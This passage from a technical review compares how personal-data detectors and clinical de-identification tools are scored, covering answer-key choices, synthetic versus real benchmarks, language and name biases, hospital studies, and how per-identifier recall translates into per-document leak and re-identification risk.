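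Tonic.ai's answer key is much broader. The items the filter missed in Tonic.ai's example passages include a tea company's email address for orders, the street address and fax number in a contract's contact block, and the last four digits of a bank card. OpenAI's email category covers only addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person. The filter therefore followed OpenAI's definition when it left the tea company's email address in place, but Tonic.ai counted this as a miss.

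The housing note shows how much the scores can change with the choice of key. The filter marked nine items at a threshold of 0.50, and the table lists the scores for those marks against three different keys.

| Answer key | Identifiers in key | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tenant's details | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Everyone's details | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
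| Everyone's details, plus the fan's brand, the depot and the appointment date | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The filter seems to favour recall when scored against the narrow key and precision when scored against the broad one, so Uppala and Tonic.ai could both be describing the same behaviour accurately.

People also disagree about which labels are correct. *RedactionBench* contains 200 documents, most of them based on real ones, with separate labels for items that a filter must always mask and items whose masking depends on context. When 85 people redacted some of the documents, they agreed with 89.4% of the mandatory labels and 94.1% of the decisions to leave text alone, but with only 47.7% of the context-dependent labels.

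The benchmark's scoring method allows for this disagreement. Masking all of a context-dependent item or leaving it alone does not affect a filter's score. The score is the sum of the fractions of each mandatory identifier that the filter masks, divided by the number of mandatory identifiers plus any penalties. If a text has four mandatory identifiers, and a filter masks three fully, half of the fourth and one harmless word, which adds a penalty of 1, it scores 3.5 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.70. On the full benchmark, Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the best language models with tools averaged 0.71.

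### Missing labels, and who corrects them

Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. OpenAI found many in PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. Some labels marked text such as "Unknown" as personal data, and OpenAI used simple rules to remove those before scoring. After that, the filter's F1 was 0.960.

OpenAI next looked at spans that the filter had marked and the answer key had not. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, reviewed each one and judged about 10,000 to be real personal data that the key had missed. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all 100. Leaving the 10,000 spans out of the error count raised precision from 0.940 to 0.968 and F1 from 0.960 to 0.974, while recall hardly changed.

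Whether to trust this depends on which part is in doubt. The sample of 100 is fairly strong evidence that most of the 10,000 labels really were missing, because a perfect score on 100 random cases would be unlikely if the true error rate were above about 3%. Three other features favour the filter:

- **Only one kind of error got corrected.** OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 review labelled spans that the filter had missed, but people agreed with only 85% of its decisions, so OpenAI left those labels alone.
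- **The review covered only what the filter had marked.** An identifier that both the filter and the key overlooked never enters the count, so the true recall is probably a little lower than 0.981.
- **The judge resembles the teacher.** A model from the same GPT-5 family labelled some of the filter's training data. If both models share a mistaken idea of what is personal, the filter's mistakes will look correct to the judge.

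The reviewers also saw GPT-5.4's decision before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. A fairer check would have people label a random sample of whole documents without seeing any model's output.

The other testers are not neutral either. Tonic.ai used its own labels on private documents, so nobody else can check them. Zaratiana and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, which makes GLiNER2-PII. They left out PII-Masking-300k because several public detectors had trained on it. That was a sound reason, but it meant leaving out the benchmark on which Privacy Filter does best. OpenAI did publish its scores with and without the correction, which adds 1.4 points to F1, much less than the differences between benchmarks.

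### Synthetic and real text

Most public benchmarks consist of invented text, because real personal data is hard to share. The three most widely used are all synthetic, and *RedactionBench* found that a typical sample in them has between three and seven labelled items, compared with a median of 108 in its own documents.

Results vary widely even among synthetic datasets. The table shows Privacy Filter's results in Uppala's evaluation, which counted a detection as correct only if it matched the exact span.

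| Dataset | Kind of text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | General | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| Nemotron-PII | General | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 |
| Kiji (English) | Customer support | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 |
| Gretel (English) | Financial documents | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 |

Recall was low on the financial documents because the answer key includes details such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which the filter did not flag. The ranking of detectors also depends on the dataset. Privacy Filter scored 0.855 to GPT-4o's 0.543 on PII-Masking-300k, but 0.464 to GPT-4o's 0.702 on SPY's medical text.

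A model can learn a synthetic benchmark from few examples. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 500 examples from PII-Masking-300k, and it scored an F1 of 0.888, higher than Privacy Filter. Real text can take more. When Tonic.ai fine-tuned Privacy Filter on its own documents, 500 examples gave an F1 of 0.92 on health records but 0.45 on web pages, and 10,000 examples raised the web figure to 0.82. Tonic.ai attributes the difficulty to the web's variety, including forum usernames, disguised contact details and foreign formats. The broad answer key also affects these figures, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the text itself.

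Zaratiana and colleagues take their model's success on SPY as a sign that training on synthetic data works for real documents. They describe SPY as naturally occurring text, but it is synthetic, so their test cannot show this. *REDACT*, which also uses synthetic data, acknowledges that it has not measured whether its results carry over to real data.

### Changing the labels and nothing else

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, an October 2026 study from Cisco, isolated the effect of labels by scoring the same predictions against two sets of labels. The researchers first defined 12 categories of structured identifier, such as card, passport and phone numbers. Each definition specifies what belongs in the category, how much evidence the text must contain, where a span starts and ends, and how to handle awkward cases. For example, the last four digits of a card count if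 the text identifies them as such, but a number in the format of a card number does not count if the text identifies it as an order number.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini to apply these definitions to 77 public datasets, totalling about 1.12 million examples, and trained a small detector on the result. They also relabelled the test portions of two synthetic benchmarks, Nemotron-PII and a newer release in the same AI4Privacy series as PII-Masking-300k. They could then compare four detectors under both the original labels and their own.

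Default thresholds differ between detectors, so Cisco's researchers set new ones. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Other papers use "false-positive rate" differently. When Uppala tells engineers to expect rates of 40–55% from Privacy Filter, the figure appears to be the share of marked spans that are wrong, or 1 minus precision, so it can't be compared with Cisco's 0.1%, which is a share of conversations.

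With outputs and thresholds unchanged, recall moved by up to 69 percentage points between the two keys.

| Dataset | Category | Detector | Recall, Cisco's labels | Recall, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | Social security number | Cisco's | 0.923 | 0.237 |
| AI4Privacy | Passport number | GLiNER2-PII | 0.825 | 0.197 |
| AI4Privacy | Credit card number | NVIDIA's GLiNER | 0.685 | 0.573 |
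| AI4Privacy | Phone number | Privacy Filter | 0.948 | 0.953 |
| Nemotron-PII | IP address | NVIDIA's GLiNER | 0.721 | 0.995 |

The AI4Privacy figures are lower when scored against the original answer key because that key labels many strings whose meaning the text never gives. For example, it labels "YV9022888" in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. In five categories, including passport and social security numbers, between 59% and 86% of labelled examples were labelled only in the original key. A word naming the category, such as "passport", appeared in 0.24% of those examples, compared with 54.2% of the examples that both keys labelled.

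On Nemotron-PII, by contrast, the main difference was that Cisco added labels for IP addresses inside web addresses, where the original key had labelled only the web addresses. NVIDIA's detector, which NVIDIA had trained on Nemotron-PII, also missed most of these IP addresses.

To check the new labels, the researchers had two other language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, judge a sample of the disagreements. The judges agreed with Cisco on 100% and 98% of the added IP addresses, but on only 68% and 72% of the labels it had removed from AI4Privacy, so about three in ten of those removals are open to question. A broader objection is that a passport number can still identify someone when the word "passport" is missing, so a filter that leaves it in the text exposes that person. Cisco's labels suit a system that treats each category differently, for example by blocking tax numbers and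 only logging phone numbers, because such a system has to distinguish one kind of number from another.

Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its own labels and in 9 of 14 under the original labels, on which it had never trained. The result under the original labels is better evidence of quality, but the comparison still favours Cisco because the researchers used their own definitions to decide which flags in the 100,000 conversations were false alarms. A rival that flagged unexplained numbers got a higher threshold, which lowered its recall under both sets of labels. When a rival was scored as missing an identifier, it had usually found it but given it the wrong category, such as labelling a French driving licence number as an IP address. A filter that masks everything it finds would still have hidden the identifier.

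The comparison included Privacy Filter only for emails and phone numbers, because its account-number category is too broad to match any of Cisco's. Privacy Filter had the best recall on AI4Privacy's phone numbers. Cisco's detector ran about ten times faster, but it does not cover names or street addresses.

### Languages and scripts

Privacy Filter performs similarly across the six European languages in PII-Masking-300k, with recall ranging from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French. Results for other languages depend heavily on the test. OpenAI wrote synthetic examples containing all kinds of personal data, while Uppala used MultiCoNER, a benchmark for finding names in encyclopaedia and news text, and scored only people's names.

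| Script | OpenAI's language | F1 | Uppala's language | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | Hindi | 0.886 | Hindi | 0.268 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.863 | Bengali | 0.198 |
| Chinese | Mandarin | 0.917 | Mandarin | 0.138 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.878 | Persian | 0.038 |
| Cyrillic | Russian | 0.895 | Ukrainian | 0.027 |
| Latin | Portuguese | 0.933 | Portuguese | 0.07 |

Uppala's figures probably exaggerate the problem, because encyclopaedias and newspapers mostly name public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to mark private people. Even in English, the filter's recall on MultiCoNER was only 0.28. Uppala also tested whether the filter does badly on scripts that its tokeniser breaks into many small pieces, and found no consistent pattern. Persian words split into about 1.65 tokens each, close to English at 1.40, yet the filter almost entirely failed on Persian. Hindi had the best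 result of any non-Latin script, although its words split into 1.94 tokens each. Uppala suspects that the training data held too little text in some languages, but could not measure this.

In OpenAI's own tests, recall was also higher in English than in 11 other languages. When a clue came just before the value, recall was 0.956 in English and ranged from 0.715 (Turkish) to 0.821 (Korean) in the others. The model card also gives a figure of 0.863 for English, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

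*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* gives the clearest evidence of a language gap because it also reports recall on only the identifiers that both answer keys labelled, so label disputes can't explain the differences. For credit card, social security and tax numbers, Cisco's detector found at least 97% in each of six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. On a slightly different set of number types, GLiNER2-PII found between 53% and 78% in the European languages, 28% in Hindi and 26% in Telugu. Its training data included neither Hindi nor Telugu.

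Personal-data formats differ between countries as well as languages. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, built 17,000 sentences around Indian, British and American identifiers and ran three popular detectors on them. Every sentence contained personal data, but the detector found none in 28% of the 51,000 results. They note that detectors mistake Indian payment IDs such as "abcd@okicici" for email addresses, and do badly on card numbers that lack the usual 16 digits. One of the three detectors, StarPII, was trained on data made for finding personal details in computer code, so the 28% is weak evidence of how a detector suited to ordinary text would do.

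### Names that detectors miss more often

Overall recall can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose a filter finds 90% of the names common in one group and 80% of those common in another, and nine in ten names in the text come from the first group. Overall recall is 0.89, but the filter exposes names from the smaller group at twice the rate.

*Behind the Mask* (2022) compared how often systems that mask personal data missed names associated with different races, ethnicities and genders. A name does not reveal a person's race or gender, but the paper argues that a group bears a higher privacy risk if detectors miss names held mostly by its members more often than other names.

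*In the Name of Fairness* (2023) applied the same idea to tools that remove names from medical records. Recall varied more with a name's popularity and the race associated with it than with gender or the decade in which the name was common. NeuroNER had large gaps by race and popularity even though it was one of the stronger tools overall. Stanza and the Microsoft and Google services were better at names from recent decades, while spaCy was better at older ones.

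Newer detectors still have trouble with names. Across the datasets in Uppala's evaluation, Privacy Filter's average F1 was 0.40 for people's names, the lowest of any category, compared with 0.78 for email addresses. SPY's author-only rule accounts for some of this, but the score for names was still only 0.39 on ordinary customer-support text. *REDACT* reports difficulty even in producing correct labels for names with patronymics (names taken from a father's) or compound surnames, which are standard in Russian and Spanish respectively.

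OpenAI warns that its filter's trouble with uncommon names may affect some demographic groups more than others. Its model card gives recall by language and by category, but not by the group associated with a name. An organisation that wants to know whether the filter protects its Nigerian or Vietnamese customers as well as its others would have to test it on their names.

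## What recall and precision has clinical de-identification reached?

Researchers have tested detectors on patients' notes since the 1990s, so medicine has the longest record of how well detectors work. The demand came from US law, which normally requires patients' consent and an ethics board's approval for research on their records. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues explain in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (2010) that these requirements no longer apply once the hospital has removed the identifiers, a step called de-identification.

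Large hospitals cannot de-identify their notes by hand. Meystre and colleagues cite a measurement of 87 seconds per note. The University of California, San Francisco, which supplied the test notes for *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (2020), holds more than 70 million notes, and one pass through them at that speed would take about 1.7 million hours.

Early test results were hard to interpret. Sweeney's Scrub system (1996), which relied on templates and word lists, found 99–100% of the identifiers in Sweeney's own test set. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) point out in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* that the system's false-positive rate and the details of the test set are not available.

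*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) explains that shared test data was held back because developers needed patient notes to build a detector, but hospitals could not release notes until a detector had cleaned them. Researchers got around this by replacing the real identifiers with surrogates and publishing the notes with the surrogates labelled. Medicine therefore has public labelled test data based on real notes, whereas most general benchmarks consist of invented text.

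### Rules and clinicians on the same notes

Neamatullah and colleagues built a rule-based system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for nurses' notes from intensive care. It compares each word with lists of names, including the hospital's own lists of patients and staff. If a name is also an ordinary English word or a medical term, the system removes it when it follows a cue such as "Dr." or "wife". This rule would have caught Dr Okonjo in the housing note. The system then rescans the patient's notes for every name it has found, which catches later mentions that lack a cue.

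On 2,434 notes, the system's recall was 0.967 and its precision was 0.749. About a quarter of the items it marked were not personal data, but the false-positive rate was only 0.002 because personal data makes up very few of the words in a note. The developers had tuned the system on these same notes, so the figures overstate its performance. On 1,836 new notes, reviewers found 90 misses, and the estimated recall was 0.943.

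Even that estimate may be slightly high. It appears to be based on the density of identifiers in the old notes, but the researchers had added 211 identifiers to those notes by hand to make the test harder. Without these, the estimate would be about 0.935. The number of notes per reviewer also suggests that only one person read each new note, and single readers miss many identifiers.

The same study measured the extent of this by comparing the marks clinicians made independently on the first set of notes with the final answer key.

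| Readers | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Two, marks combined | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Three, marks combined | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Single clinicians missed 19% of items and pairs missed 6%. If their misses were independent, pairs would have missed about 4%, so the two readers tended to overlook some of the same items. The rule-based system matched a pair of clinicians on recall, but its precision was far lower.

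In later studies, human annotators matched the reference annotations more closely. Deleger, Molnar and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification*, used 3,503 notes from a children's hospital. Their two human annotators had recall of 0.92 and 0.95, and their best system had 0.93. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), working in Oxford, scored one clinician's marks against another's in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* and found recall of 0.986 and precision of 0.967.

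The Oxford clinicians disagreed only when one of them had missed a word, and once someone pointed it out, they agreed on whether it was an identifier. People agreed much less in *RedactionBench*, where whether to mask an item often depended on context. A fixed list of categories, such as the one in US health law, settles most of those questions in advance, so the remaining errors are mostly oversights.

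### The i2b2 tasks

Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside (i2b2), a US research programme, ran the first shared de-identification task in 2006. The organisers gave every team the same notes and scored their results against the same answer key.

The notes were 889 discharge summaries from Partners Healthcare, a hospital group in Massachusetts. An existing detector marked the identifiers, then three annotators reviewed each record in turn and settled disagreements by discussion. The organisers replaced all the identifiers with surrogates, which made the task harder than it would have been with the original notes. They invented names that appear in no dictionary, such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital", which raised the share of words not found in dictionaries from 20% to 73% in patients' names. They also gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases, treatments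 and medical tests.

Seven teams trained their systems on 669 records and ran them on the other 220. The organisers scored the results both by word and by whole identifier, which counted only if its category and exact extent were both right. The best systems had an F1 above 0.98 by word, but all the systems scored lower by whole identifier. Systems that learned from the labelled notes and used patterns as clues did best, and the only purely rule-based system came last. Diagnostic Imaging's *de identification challenge spurs automatic schemes* reports that one team adapted an existing name-finding tool to reach an F1 of 0.966 in four hours, and 0.974 with further tuning.

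These totals can be high even when a system does poorly on rare categories. The test records contained 5,245 identifiers, but only 119 were locations and 58 were phone numbers. A system that missed all of these but found every other identifier would still have a recall of 0.966. Every team's F1 for locations was below 0.80. The best system on locations missed 38 of the 119 completely and marked only part of another seven.

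Uzuner and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to other hospitals. The records nearly always referred to patients as "Mr. Smith" or "Ms. Jane Doe", never as "Bill", so the systems learned to rely on titles. A demonstration program that Uzuner's team built with similar methods did well on the test data but had serious lapses on examples that visitors typed in.

The second task, in 2014, used 1,304 records from 296 patients. It included several records for most patients because details that are harmless in one record can identify someone when combined with details in another. The answer key also covered identifiers outside the legal list, such as doctors' names and patients' professions. Stubbs and Uzuner, in the paper that introduced the corpus, report that the annotators' average F1 against the final key was 0.927, scored by word. The competing systems' average F1 was 0.872,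 scored by whole identifier, and the best system reached 0.964. Scoring by whole identifier is usually stricter, so the best system probably agreed with the key more closely than a typical annotator did. It had the advantage of training on 790 records labelled under the same rules.

The 2014 records appear to come from Partners, the hospital group that also supplied the 2006 records. If so, a detector that does well on both corpora has succeeded with only one hospital group's notes. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (2019), which used the 2014 corpus, gives Partners as the source. Ford and colleagues' 2025 review names MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, apparently by mistake.

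The 2014 corpus also provides little evidence about some kinds of identifier. According to the counts in *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, dates make up 43% of the 11,462 identifiers in the test records, which include only one email address and no web addresses.

A 2016 follow-up task, run by the psychiatric research programme CEGS N-GRID, used 1,000 psychiatric intake records. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* (2024) reports that this corpus is no longer in circulation because of privacy concerns. The two Partners corpora are therefore the only remaining public English-language collections from the shared tasks.

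### Moving to another hospital or language

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, tested existing tools on its own notes. In *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*, Ferrández, South and colleagues (2012) ran five tools on 225 documents of many types, containing 5,416 identifiers. Three tools, including the MIT system, used rules. The other two, MIST and HIDE, learn from labelled examples. The researchers first trained these two on the 2006 i2b2 records, then on the Veterans documents, training on nine-tenths, testing on the remaining tenth, and rotating the tenths. The table counts any overlap with an identifier as a hit, whatever its category, so its scores are the most favourable to the tools.

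| Tool | Prepared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Scrubber | Its own rules | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| MeDS | Its own rules | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| MIT system | Its own rules | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| MIST | 2006 i2b2 records | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| HIDE | 2006 i2b2 records | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| MIST | Veterans documents | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| HIDE | Veterans documents | 0.95 | 0.76 |

No tool reached the researchers' target of 0.90 recall and 0.80 precision. The machine-learning tools trained on i2b2 rarely marked text incorrectly, but they missed more than half the identifiers.

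Part of the drop came from the broader Veterans answer key, which labelled every mention of a healthcare unit, even "the clinic". These mentions made up 27% of the identifiers, and the MIT system found 12% of them. Without that category, its recall would have been about 0.80, still well below the 0.94 estimated for new notes from its home hospital. Scoring any overlap as a hit also hid partial leaks. MeDS detected at least part of 99% of patients' names but covered only 69% completely, so many names would have remained partly visible.

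Local training helped the common categories most. HIDE's recall rose from 0.73 to 0.94 for dates and from 0.09 to 0.61 for healthcare units, but fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for patients' names. The 225 documents contained 2,547 dates but only 206 patients' names, so the tool had few names to learn from.

Moving a system to another language is harder still. Ford and colleagues report that an early rule-based approach developed on American nursing notes reached, at best, a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.75. When researchers applied it to notes in a new language, recall was at most 0.76 and precision at most 0.23, meaning that more than three-quarters of the items it flagged were wrong.

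One approach avoids much of this problem by using information the hospital already has. A detector at South London and Maudsley, a mental-health trust, looks up the patient's name in the record system and searches that patient's documents for it. Ford and colleagues report 98% precision and recall for this detector, and say that an Australian system built on the same idea removed every patient's name in its test. Filters for web text or chatbot prompts have no such records to consult, so these results don't apply to them.

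### The Oxford benchmark

Kuo and colleagues tested newer tools on 3,650 records from a group of hospitals in Oxford. The records were mainly radiology and histopathology reports (descriptions of scans and tissue samples), which earlier public corpora seldom include. Clinicians labelled 17,496 words as identifying, 3.65% of the text. The researchers compared four tools made for de-identification with five general language models, which they prompted with up to ten worked examples.

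| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician scored against another | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| Microsoft Azure de-identification service | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.939 |
| AnonCAT, adapted to the hospital | 0.978 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Phi-3-mini, ten examples | 0.297 | 0.904 | 0.448 |
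| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 0.077 | 0.990 | 0.198 |
| Gemma 7B, ten examples | 0.021 | 0.905 | 0.041 |

Llama 3 8B had the highest recall in the table, above even the clinician's, but its precision was so low that about 12 of every 13 words it removed were not identifying. Those words included diagnoses and symptoms. Gemma also added text that appeared nowhere in the record, including a past injury and treatment advice.

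GPT-4's performance depended heavily on the type of document, with an F1 of 0.949 on general histopathology reports and 0.672 on reports of bone and joint X-rays. The histopathology reports follow templates, with identifiers in consistent formats. The X-ray reports are free text and mention fractures named after people, which a detector can mistake for a patient's or doctor's name. Identifiers were also more common in some document types than in others, which would affect precision even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The Azure service and the adapted AnonCAT varied less between document types. A hospital that tested GPT-4 only on histopathology reports would have greatly overestimated its performance on the X-ray reports.

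Recall also varied by category, and adapting a tool could make one category better and another worse.

| Tool | Names | Dates | Medical record numbers | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure service | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| AnonCAT, as supplied | 0.981 | 0.824 | 0.528 | 0.236 |
| AnonCAT, adapted | 0.785 | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.987 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.994 |

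AnonCAT at first missed most phone numbers because the hospitals use short internal extensions and pager numbers. Training on 365 local examples fixed that, but the tool then missed about one name in five. Kuo and colleagues suspect that it lost some of what it had learned earlier. Its overall score still improved, so the drop in recall for names was not visible from that score alone.

The names column mostly shows how well tools find clinicians' names. Only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients, so missing all 31 would lower a tool's recall for names by less than half a percentage point. This imbalance is common in clinical notes. Neamatullah and colleagues' labelled nursing notes had 593 clinicians' names and 54 patients' names. A hospital that mainly wants to protect patients needs a separate recall figure for patients' names.

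All five language models date from the first half of 2024, and hospitals have published few tests of later ones. *Anonymization of Portuguese Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) extends the work to a heart hospital in São Paulo, whose notes contain names of European, African, Asian and Indigenous origin. Tonic.ai tested a newer detector, Privacy Filter, on health records, but used a much broader answer key than hospitals do.

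### Counting by note in Bordeaux

In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) worked with notes that nurses write when patients arrive at the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital. They wanted a model small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, because sending notes to an outside provider such as OpenAI raises legal problems. Prompting alone gave no useful results, so they fine-tuned three open models on 6,097 labelled notes, about half of them chosen to include unusual identifiers, and tested the models on 3,000 randomly selected notes.

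The models were scored by identifier and by note. Among notes that contain identifiers, recall by note is the share from which the model removed every identifier.

| Model | F1 by identifier | Recall by note |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.875 | 0.689 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.869 | 0.642 |

Recall by note is lower than recall by identifier because a single miss fails the whole note, and a note with several identifiers gives the model several chances to miss one. It also differs more between models. Mistral leads Llama 2 by 9 percentage points in recall by identifier and by 24 in recall by note.

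The per-note figure is more useful for privacy, because one missed name can expose a patient however many other identifiers the model removed. Of the 3,000 test notes, 935 contained identifiers, and Mistral left identifying text in about 63 of them. That count can't be inferred from an F1 of 0.967. Those 63 notes are 6.7% of the notes with identifiers but only 2.1% of all the notes, so a hospital that divided by all 3,000 would report a leak rate about a third as high.

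The Bordeaux notes were also easier to de-identify completely because they contained few identifiers. They averaged about 440 characters, and those with identifiers had about two each. The discharge summaries in the 2006 i2b2 corpus had about 22 each, so a detector with the same recall per identifier would remove every identifier from far fewer of them.

Recall by note counts a leftover date the same as a leftover name, and it doesn't penalize false alarms, so a filter that deleted every word would score 1.0. To check for false alarms, Dorémus and colleagues compared the output with the correctly redacted text and found that Mistral had changed very little beyond what needed redacting.

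Recall by note for names alone was 0.992. Only four of the 3,000 notes still contained a name. Three of those names belonged to medical staff and one to a patient.

### Which identifiers fail most

If names were left in only four of the Bordeaux notes, at least 59 of the 63 notes that failed did so because of something else. Nearly all the other identifiers in the test set were places, dates or phone numbers.

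Systems also did worst on locations in the 2006 task. Uzuner and colleagues explain that phrases such as "admitted to" and words such as "Hospital" signal a hospital name, but few words signal a town. The training records also contained only 144 locations, compared with 5,167 dates.

In the Veterans documents, the tools did even worse on names of organisations outside healthcare and details of military deployments. The deployment details included units and bases that could narrow a patient down to a small group. Before training on Veterans documents, no tool fully covered more than 20% of the organisations or 7% of the deployments, and training on them raised the best figures only to 25% and 21%. Few other hospitals record such details, so developers elsewhere had no reason to write rules for them.

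Systems miss numbers in local formats for a similar reason. In 2006, the best system on phone numbers missed a pager number, several extensions, and "(692) 673 3025", the last apparently because of its unusual spacing. Rules do well when the format is fixed. All three rule-based tools found all 16 social security numbers in the Veterans documents, while MIST, trained on the i2b2 records, found only nine.

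Many of the identifiers that detectors miss most often are quasi-identifiers, such as towns, workplaces and dates. Together, these can identify a patient even after the detector has removed the patient's name.

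## How much risk remains at a given recall, and where should the threshold sit?

The gap between recall per identifier and recall per document, which the Bordeaux notes showed, grows as documents get longer.

### From identifiers to documents

Suppose a detector catches each of a document's k identifiers independently with probability r. It catches all of them with probability r^k, so the chance that at least one remains is 1 − r^k. The discharge summaries in the 2006 i2b2 task averaged close to 20 identifiers. At a recall of 0.99, a summary with 20 identifiers has a 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18 chance of still containing at least one.

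| Recall | 2 identifiers | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 100 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The last column is realistic for long documents, since the median document in *RedactionBench* has 108 labelled items. If each document has 20 identifiers, recall would have to reach 0.9995, or one miss in 2,000 identifiers, to keep leaks to 1% of documents.

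Misses are rarely independent. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will often miss it again, and one awkward type of document can account for most of the errors. In 100 documents with 20 identifiers each, a recall of 0.99 means 20 misses, which could fall in 20 different documents or all in one. The formula's answer of 18 affected documents is therefore near the worst case.

Suppose instead that the detector is perfect on nine-tenths of the documents and has a recall of 0.90 on the rest. Average recall is still 0.99, but only 9% of documents leak, half the earlier figure. In the difficult tenth, 88% of documents leak, and documents in that tenth leak two identifiers on average. Concentrating the misses in this way exposes fewer people but reveals more about each person exposed.

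Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, ran a rule-based detector on the 2006 i2b2 records. It caught 80% of direct identifiers, but it caught all of them in only 19% of the documents. For quasi-identifiers, they assumed that a reader needs at least two from the same document to identify someone. If misses were independent, 46.7% of documents would have leaked two or more, but 37.0% did. Assuming independence overstated the risk by about a quarter, so it gives a cautious estimate when an operator knows only the recall per identifier.

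### From a leak to an identified person

A missed identifier does harm only if someone finds it and uses it. Scaiano and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of a leak by the chance that a reader recognises the leaked value as real and the chance that anyone tries to identify people in the data. Ford and colleagues do the same but replace the last factor with the chance that a motivated attacker gets access to the text.

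The table applies the chain to 10,000 discharge summaries with the 18% leak rate above. It assumes that any recognised leak identifies the patient, which overstates the risk from leaks such as a common first name. The access figure of 0.01 is invented.

| How the hospital shares the notes | Recognition | Access | Patients identified, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with placeholders | 1 | 1 | 1,820 |
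| Public, with surrogates | 0.1 | 1 | 182 |
| Restricted, with placeholders | 1 | 0.01 | 18 |
| Restricted, with surrogates | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 |

The averages in the restricted rows are misleading because an intruder who gets in can read every note. With placeholders, the average of 18 exposures reflects a 1% chance of 1,820 exposures and a 99% chance of none.

The probability that an attacker recognizes a missed name as real is the least certain part of the estimate. The value of 0.1 applies only when the filter inserts surrogates, which make a missed name hard to spot. If the filter inserts [NAME] tags instead, a missed name is obvious and the probability is 1. Scaiano and colleagues took 0.1 from an earlier experiment and noted that other work had found 0. Ford and colleagues put it close to zero, citing studies in which even clinicians looking at their own patients' notes could hardly ever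 pick out the real values. The readers in those studies were people, but an attacker can now use a program.

The recognition probability also depends on recall, because a reader who keeps finding real names will stop believing that the others are invented. If recall is 0.4 for every document and recognition stays at 0.1, the estimated risk is only (1 − 0.4) × 0.1 = 0.06, which looks acceptable even though the detector fails on most documents. Scaiano and colleagues guard against this by using 0.1 only when the detector fully clears at least 90% of the documents containing that kind of direct identifier. The estimated risk therefore jumps at that threshold. It is 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 at a recall of 0.90 and 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 at 0.89, so a drop of one percentage point in recall multiplies it by eleven.

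In the researchers' own case study of 120 documents from the University of Michigan, the detector missed 2.4% of direct identifiers and 12.4% of quasi-identifiers. After applying the whole chain of assumptions, they estimated the risk of re-identification at 0.74% and 0.22%, respectively. For quasi-identifiers, the assumptions reduced the figure more than fiftyfold. Four of the researchers owned a stake in a company that develops de-identification software.

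Ford and colleagues conclude that the overall risk is close to zero for notes held in Britain's secure data environments, where vetted researchers cannot take the data away or bring in other datasets to match against it. Their 1–3% figure for the chance of a leak is a miss rate per identifier, and the rate per document would be several times higher. The conclusion still holds because access is so restricted, but it doesn't apply to text that a company publishes or uses to train a public model.

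One review, cited as evidence that the remaining risk is low, found only six published attacks on health data, none involving clinical text. Only one targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard, and it identified 0.013% of the people. But those attacks predate language models that can search the web, and attackers have little reason to publish their successes.

Another assumption in the chain is that an identifier the detector catches carries no further risk. If that were true, a detector with perfect recall would make the text anonymous.

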